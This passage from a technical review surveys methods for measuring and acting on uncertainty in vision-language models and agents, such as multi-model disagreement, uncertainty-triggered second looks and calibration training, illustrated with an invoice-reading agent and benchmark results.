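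Much of this gain could come simply from tracking how long an attempt has run, because successful attempts tend to end earlier than failing ones. If a fifth of attempts succeed in 12 steps each and the rest fail after 50, successful attempts contribute only 6% of all steps, and nearly every late step belongs to a failure. A score that just falls with each step would then appear to predict success well. In Hathidara's data, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output had AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, better than the trained confidence in two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed the influence of both, the trained confidence still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, so it had learned more than those two signals. Lin and colleagues found the same problem in runs of up to 50 steps, where stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the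 step number.

In a second experiment, the agent trained on its own live attempts at ALFWorld tasks. Hathidara tested four variants of the reward and looked mainly at the first three steps, where the step count doesn't help predict success. AUROC for these steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the variant. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, compared with 20% for all attempts. The agent's overall success rate stayed about the same. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to at most 0.12, largely because the agent's confidence dropped to match its low success rate.

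The training mostly taught the agent to recognize tasks it would fail. Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same ALFWorld task and found that confidence separated them no better than before training. In TextWorld, this separation improved during the first few steps. If the ALFWorld result carries over to visual agents, an invoice agent trained this way could send every crumpled receipt to a clerk but could not identify which ones it had misread.

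### Several models looking at one image

Developers can also have several models examine the same image. *CUSP* (Yu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measures the uncertainty of such a group. As with semantic entropy, each vision-language model answers ten times and another model groups the answers by meaning. The software then finds what share of each model's answers has each meaning, and averages these shares across the models. The entropy of the averages, called collective uncertainty, equals the models' average individual entropy plus the disagreement between them, which is the Jensen–Shannon divergence extended to more than two models. The same split separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, but here real models replace the hypothetical family. The table applies the split, in bits, to three models reading an invoice total.

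| Readings | Average individual entropy | Disagreement | Collective entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model is split evenly between $1,240.00 and $7,240.00 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two always read $7,240.00 and one always reads $1,240.00 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| All three always read $7,240.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two cases have similar total uncertainty but call for different responses. If every model is uncertain, the photograph is probably unclear and the agent should take another. If the models are confident but their readings differ, a person or another model could compare the readings. In the third case there is no warning, even if the true total is $1,240.00.

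Yu and colleagues tested groups of three models on 600 questions from ScienceQA and MMMU-Pro. Collective uncertainty detected wrong group answers with an AUROC of 0.76 for small open models and 0.91 for large ones. For commercial models, disagreement alone worked best, with an AUROC of 0.82. Pooling also improved accuracy, with groups of small models answering correctly 79% of the time, compared with 66% for the average member.

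The results were much weaker when the models worked as agents. A text-only model coordinated three small vision-language models over three rounds, asking them for evidence about an image and then answering a question. It got 63 of 100 questions right. The highest collective uncertainty in any round predicted the 37 failures with an AUROC of 0.62. With so few failures, the margin of error is about ±0.12, so the range extends down to chance (0.5). The average entropy of the individual models had an AUROC of 0.59, so measuring the group as a whole added little.

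The score measures only the three models' agreement on the evidence they supplied, so it can't detect errors that arise when they describe the image correctly but the coordinating model draws the wrong conclusion. Yu and colleagues found that the signal weakened in later rounds, as the models resolved what was unclear in the image and more of the remaining errors came from reasoning and combining evidence. They scored only completed runs, so they did not test whether an agent could use the signal to stop or look again.

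Agreement between models is least informative when they share a bias. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, three models forecast whether programming tasks would succeed or fail before the work began. They agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right. When the models searched for bugs first, they agreed on only 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared forecasts were right.

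## Trials in which an uncertainty score triggers a second look

A warning score helps an invoice agent only if the agent treats doubtful readings differently and that treatment works better. The right treatment depends on why the reading is doubtful.

| Response | Doubt it can resolve | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarge part of the image or take a new one | Fine detail that the model missed | The model saw the detail but misinterpreted it |
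| Call a visual tool, such as text recognition | Weaknesses of this particular model | The tool makes the same mistake, or a new one |
| Ask the user | An unclear request, such as which of two amounts to pay | The user doesn't know either |
| Use a stronger model | Gaps in skill or knowledge | The photograph is unreadable |
| Abstain | None, but it prevents a wrong action | Too many cases go to a clerk |

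A response to uncertainty achieves little if it doesn't address the model's weakness. The driving robot of Bhatt and colleagues looked again when its weak point was planning. Handing uncertain cases to a stronger model can help, as it did in the SafeGround tests when Gemini took over uncertain clicks.

### Second looks at random

A second look takes extra computation, which can improve answers even if the score is useless. To separate the score's effect from that of the extra computation, a study can compare score-triggered second looks with the same number of extra model calls on randomly chosen cases, or with a second look at every case.

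Suppose a model reads 900 of 1,000 invoices correctly. A second look corrects half of the wrong readings but makes 5% of the right ones wrong. An uncertainty score flags 200 invoices, which include 60 of the 100 errors.

| Invoices that get a second look | Errors corrected | Right readings spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |
| The 200 that the score flags | 30 | 7 | 92.3% |
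| 200 at random | 10 | 9 | 90.1% |
| All 1,000 | 50 | 45 | 90.5% |

Here the score accounts for nearly all the gain. If second looks never turned a correct reading into a wrong one, checking every invoice would give the best result, 95%, and the score would only save money. None of the trials below triggered second looks at random, but some made comparisons close to that.

### InEx, from attention to image editing

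Yang, Yuan and colleagues, in *InEx*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, combine an internal check while the model writes with outside checks of the finished answer:

1. For each attention head, software computes the entropy of the attention on the text and of the attention on the image, and divides the first by the second. A ratio of 0.55 or more counts as a warning.
2. After a warning, the software feeds relevant image tokens back into the model and switches off the heads with high ratios. This produces a second set of scores for the next token.
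3. The software combines the two sets of scores and chooses the token.
4. Once the answer is complete, another model checks it against a detailed caption of the image. If the caption supports the answer, InEx returns it.
5. If not, the first model revises its answer and an image editor changes the picture to match. CLIP then compares the edited picture with the original. If they are similar enough, InEx accepts the answer, and otherwise the revisions and checks continue.

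The last step assumes that a true answer gives the editor little to change. If the model reports a dolphin on the rocks where the photograph shows a seagull, the editor has to draw a dolphin, which should lower the similarity. Changing one digit on an invoice would alter the picture far less, so this check would probably miss a misread total.

The third step can also work against the second look. When the two sets of scores are close, InEx adds them. When they differ, its formula with the published settings is

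combined score = 2 × original score − second score

Suppose the original scores are 2.0 for "7" and 1.8 for "1", and the second look changes them to 1.8 and 2.2. InEx's combined scores are then 2.2 for "7" and 1.4 for "1", so the lead of "7" grows from 0.2 to 0.8 even though the second look scored "1" higher.

The paper reports gains of 4% to 27% over earlier methods, some of which made the model worse. On LLaVA-Bench, for example, one of them lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 63.4 to 49.8, while InEx raised it to 66.5. Compared with LLaVA on its own, InEx improved accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points on POPE and by about 3 to 5 points on five other benchmarks.

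The tests of InEx's separate parts do not isolate the uncertainty score, because removing the internal check removes both the score and the extra processing it triggers. On POPE, average accuracy was 79.8% with no parts added, 88.7% with all of them, and between 83.2% and 87.8% with only some. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they raised the warning threshold, so the extra processing seems to help, but they did not test whether it would help as much at random tokens. The outside checks don't use the entropy ratio, since they start with a comparison that InEx makes for every answer.

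### Choosing between two tools

Zhi, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing and Reasoning with Confidence*, use uncertainty to choose between answers. Their system, SRICE, runs two tools on every image, one that outlines objects pixel by pixel and one that draws boxes around them. Conformal calibration on 5,000 labeled photographs corrects some of the tools' typical errors, for instance by enlarging boxes that might cut off part of an object. For each tool, the vision-language model picks a relevant region and answers the question with that region enlarged.

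SRICE then keeps the answer with the lower uncertainty score, which is the average number of tokens needed to reach 90% of the probability at each step. A step where the model gives 0.55 to "7" and 0.43 to "1" counts as two tokens, while a step where it gives 0.97 to "7" counts as one.

Across five benchmarks, the base model averaged 66.2%. Adding one uncalibrated tool raised this to 67.6% or 68.4%, depending on the tool, and calibration raised it further to 69.8% or 69.5%. Using uncertainty to choose between the two calibrated answers gave an average of 70.8%.

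These figures allow a fair comparison with choosing between the two answers at random, which Zhi and colleagues do not make. Random choice would take almost the same amount of computation and average about 69.7% accuracy. The score therefore adds a little over one point, while the tools and their calibration account for about three and a half. Choosing by token entropy gave 70.2%, only about half a point better than random choice.

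### Checking every claim in a description

CLOSE deletes a doubtful object while the model is still writing. *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) checks the finished description instead. A text model, Claude, breaks the description into small yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a truck?", and rewords each one several times. The vision-language model is given the image and answers every version. Claude then rewrites the description to fit the more confident answers.

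The method, called TACO, measures confidence either by agreement alone or by agreement weighted by token probability. If four of five versions get a "yes", each with a probability of 0.9, the agreement is 0.8 and the weighted score is 4 × 0.9 / 5 = 0.72.

On AMBER's image descriptions, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses that contained a hallucination fell from 49.5% to 28.8% with the weighted score, while the share of real objects mentioned fell only from 51.1% to 49.0%. With agreement alone, the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B's hallucination rate fell less, from 34.8% to 28.4%. For CogVLM2, TACO reduced hallucinations in descriptions but lowered accuracy on POPE's easiest questions from 88.5% to between 86.1% and 87.4%.

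TACO checks everything, so these results don't show whether a score can pick out the answers that need checking. It also takes a lot of computation. A description with five claims and five versions of each question requires 25 calls to the vision-language model and seven to the text model. Liu and colleagues compared TACO with a single answer and with a decoding method that takes less computation, but not with another method that makes as many calls.

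On POPE's hardest questions, TACO raised LLaVA's accuracy from 79.6% to 81.7% without the rewording and to 84.9% with it. Part of TACO's benefit may come from correcting a general tendency to answer "yes" too often. On HallusionBench, a set of deliberately misleading questions, LLaVA's share of "yes" answers was 12 percentage points too high, and TACO reduced this excess to at most two points.

### Carrying doubt forward

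*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* tests a trigger in agents that take many steps. At each step, the agent states its confidence and explains any doubt, and both stay in its memory. For example, an invoice agent that noted "the first digit may be a 1" would still have that note when it reached the payment form.

If confidence is below a threshold, usually between 0.80 and 0.95, the agent reconsiders before acting. It produces three new proposals that address the stated doubt, adds up the confidence scores for each distinct action and divides each sum by three. Suppose two proposals are to reread the total, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and the third is to pay, with a confidence of 0.95. Rereading scores 0.57 and paying scores 0.32, so the agent rereads the total.

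The table shows results on 140 household tasks (ALFWorld) and 140 shopping tasks (WebShop). Calibration error compares the agent's confidence at its last step with whether the task succeeded.

| Method | Household success | Household calibration error | Shopping success | Shopping calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reflection | 63.6% | 0.31 | 29.3% | 0.34 |
| Simple reflection at every step | 66.4% | 0.26 | 33.4% | 0.31 |
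| Vote among six samples at every step | 69.5% | 0.19 | 37.1% | 0.23 |
| Doubt kept in memory only | 65.7% | 0.11 | 31.4% | 0.19 |
| Triggered reflection only | 72.9% | 0.21 | 38.6% | 0.21 |
| Both | 74.3% | 0.17 | 42.9% | 0.19 |

Keeping doubt in memory mainly improved calibration, and reflection mainly improved success. In the household tasks, adding reflection to memory increased success but also raised the calibration error from 0.11 to 0.17.

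This study is better controlled than most because it includes two comparison methods that intervene at every step. The six-sample vote is the stricter test because it also uses a lot of computation. The full method beat it by only seven or eight tasks in each environment, which could be chance. Simple reflection at every step did worse, but it also lacked the stated doubt and the three proposals, so the trigger may not explain the difference. Testing a random trigger with the same reflection procedure would show whether the uncertainty trigger itself helps.

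The improvement over the plain agent, which does not reflect, is more convincing. In the household tasks, the full method succeeded on 20 of the 51 tasks that the plain agent had failed, and failed 5 of the 89 that the plain agent had completed. In one of those five, the agent had correctly found a pen, but its reflection raised the possibility that the object was a pencil, so the agent searched elsewhere and ran out of steps.

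The trigger was less selective at a higher threshold. In a separate test in which the agent could see its full history, it reflected on 36% of steps and succeeded on 88% of tasks at a threshold of 0.85. At 0.90, it reflected on 77% of steps and succeeded on 92% of tasks. Both environments consist of text, so the study does not show that the method would catch a misread image.

### Zooming in and looking back

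A second look can make a model less accurate at choosing where to click on a screen. In *UI-Zoomer*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier method that zooms in on every screenshot in the ScreenSpot-v2 benchmark. Accuracy fell from 81.8% to 77.2%, and the run took about 11 times as long. They attribute the drop to easy cases, where cropping removes surroundings that the model was using.

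UI-Zoomer zooms in only when the model seems uncertain. The model marks the target with a box eight times, and software adds the average overlap between the boxes to the average token probability. If the sum is high, the system uses the box with the most support. Otherwise, it crops the screenshot around the boxes, more widely when they are more scattered, and the model tries once more. *AutoFocus* (Yao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses the probabilities of the coordinate tokens to decide where to zoom.

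UI-Zoomer raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 27.6% to 41.0% on the crowded screens of ScreenSpot-Pro, and UI-Venus-7B's from 94.0% to 94.9% on the easier ScreenSpot-v2. Its threshold for triggering a second look was tuned separately for each model and benchmark, so the gains might be smaller on a new kind of screen.

*When to Think and When to Look* (Bi, Bellos and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to using a random trigger. Its software monitors a model's reasoning trace for phrases such as "hmm" and "wait", then inserts a sentence beginning "Looking back at the image". Such phrases are a poor reason to ask a person to check the answer, but a false alarm here only adds a sentence to the trace. The researchers also inserted the same kind of sentence at fixed intervals, with five different settings.

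| Model | No inserted sentences | Fixed intervals | After signs of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 59.3% | 51.1–59.1% | 61.6% |
| InternVL3.5 | 57.8% | 52.2–60.4% | 59.2% |

For Qwen, looking back after signs of uncertainty helped but looking back at fixed intervals never did, which is good evidence that timing matters. The InternVL result is weaker evidence because one fixed-interval setting beat the uncertainty trigger. The Qwen figures also match the ones Bi and colleagues list elsewhere for design questions alone, so the comparison may cover only a small part of the benchmark.

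### When the second look repeats the first error

Asking again helps only if the model sometimes gets the answer right. On ScreenSpot-Pro, UI-Venus-7B hit 50.0% of the targets with one attempt and 58.2% with at least one of eight attempts. All eight missed the other 42%, so no vote among them could have found those targets. An enlarged crop can help because it gives the model detail it did not have before.

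A model can repeatedly make the same confident error about an image. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that a model's sampled answers vary little when its internal representation of an ambiguous image is overconfident. Rewording the question produces more variety, but much of it reflects the wording rather than the image, so they keep the question fixed and alter only the image.

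A model may also be a poor judge of its own attempts. In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) had six small models answer 754 geometry questions four times each. They compared taking the most common answer with asking the model to choose the best one. The most common answer was more accurate for four of the six models. One model was right 44.2% of the time with a single answer, 46.4% with the most common answer and 27.5% when it chose for itself. Showing the models the diagram again while they chose made little difference for four of them and made the other two less accurate.

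Reflection can even make an error harder to detect. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, confidence rose in more than 90% of the cases that triggered reflection, and it often rose more in failed tasks than in successful ones. The paper uses the term "delusional confirmation" for cases where the agent starts with a justified doubt, then finds a plausible but wrong explanation and becomes confident in it. So if an invoice agent reconsiders its reading of $7,240.00 and its confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the increase is weak evidence that the reading is right.

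The second look should bring in evidence that the first one lacked. A sharper photograph can make a blurred digit readable, but it won't help if the agent copied a legible subtotal instead of the total.
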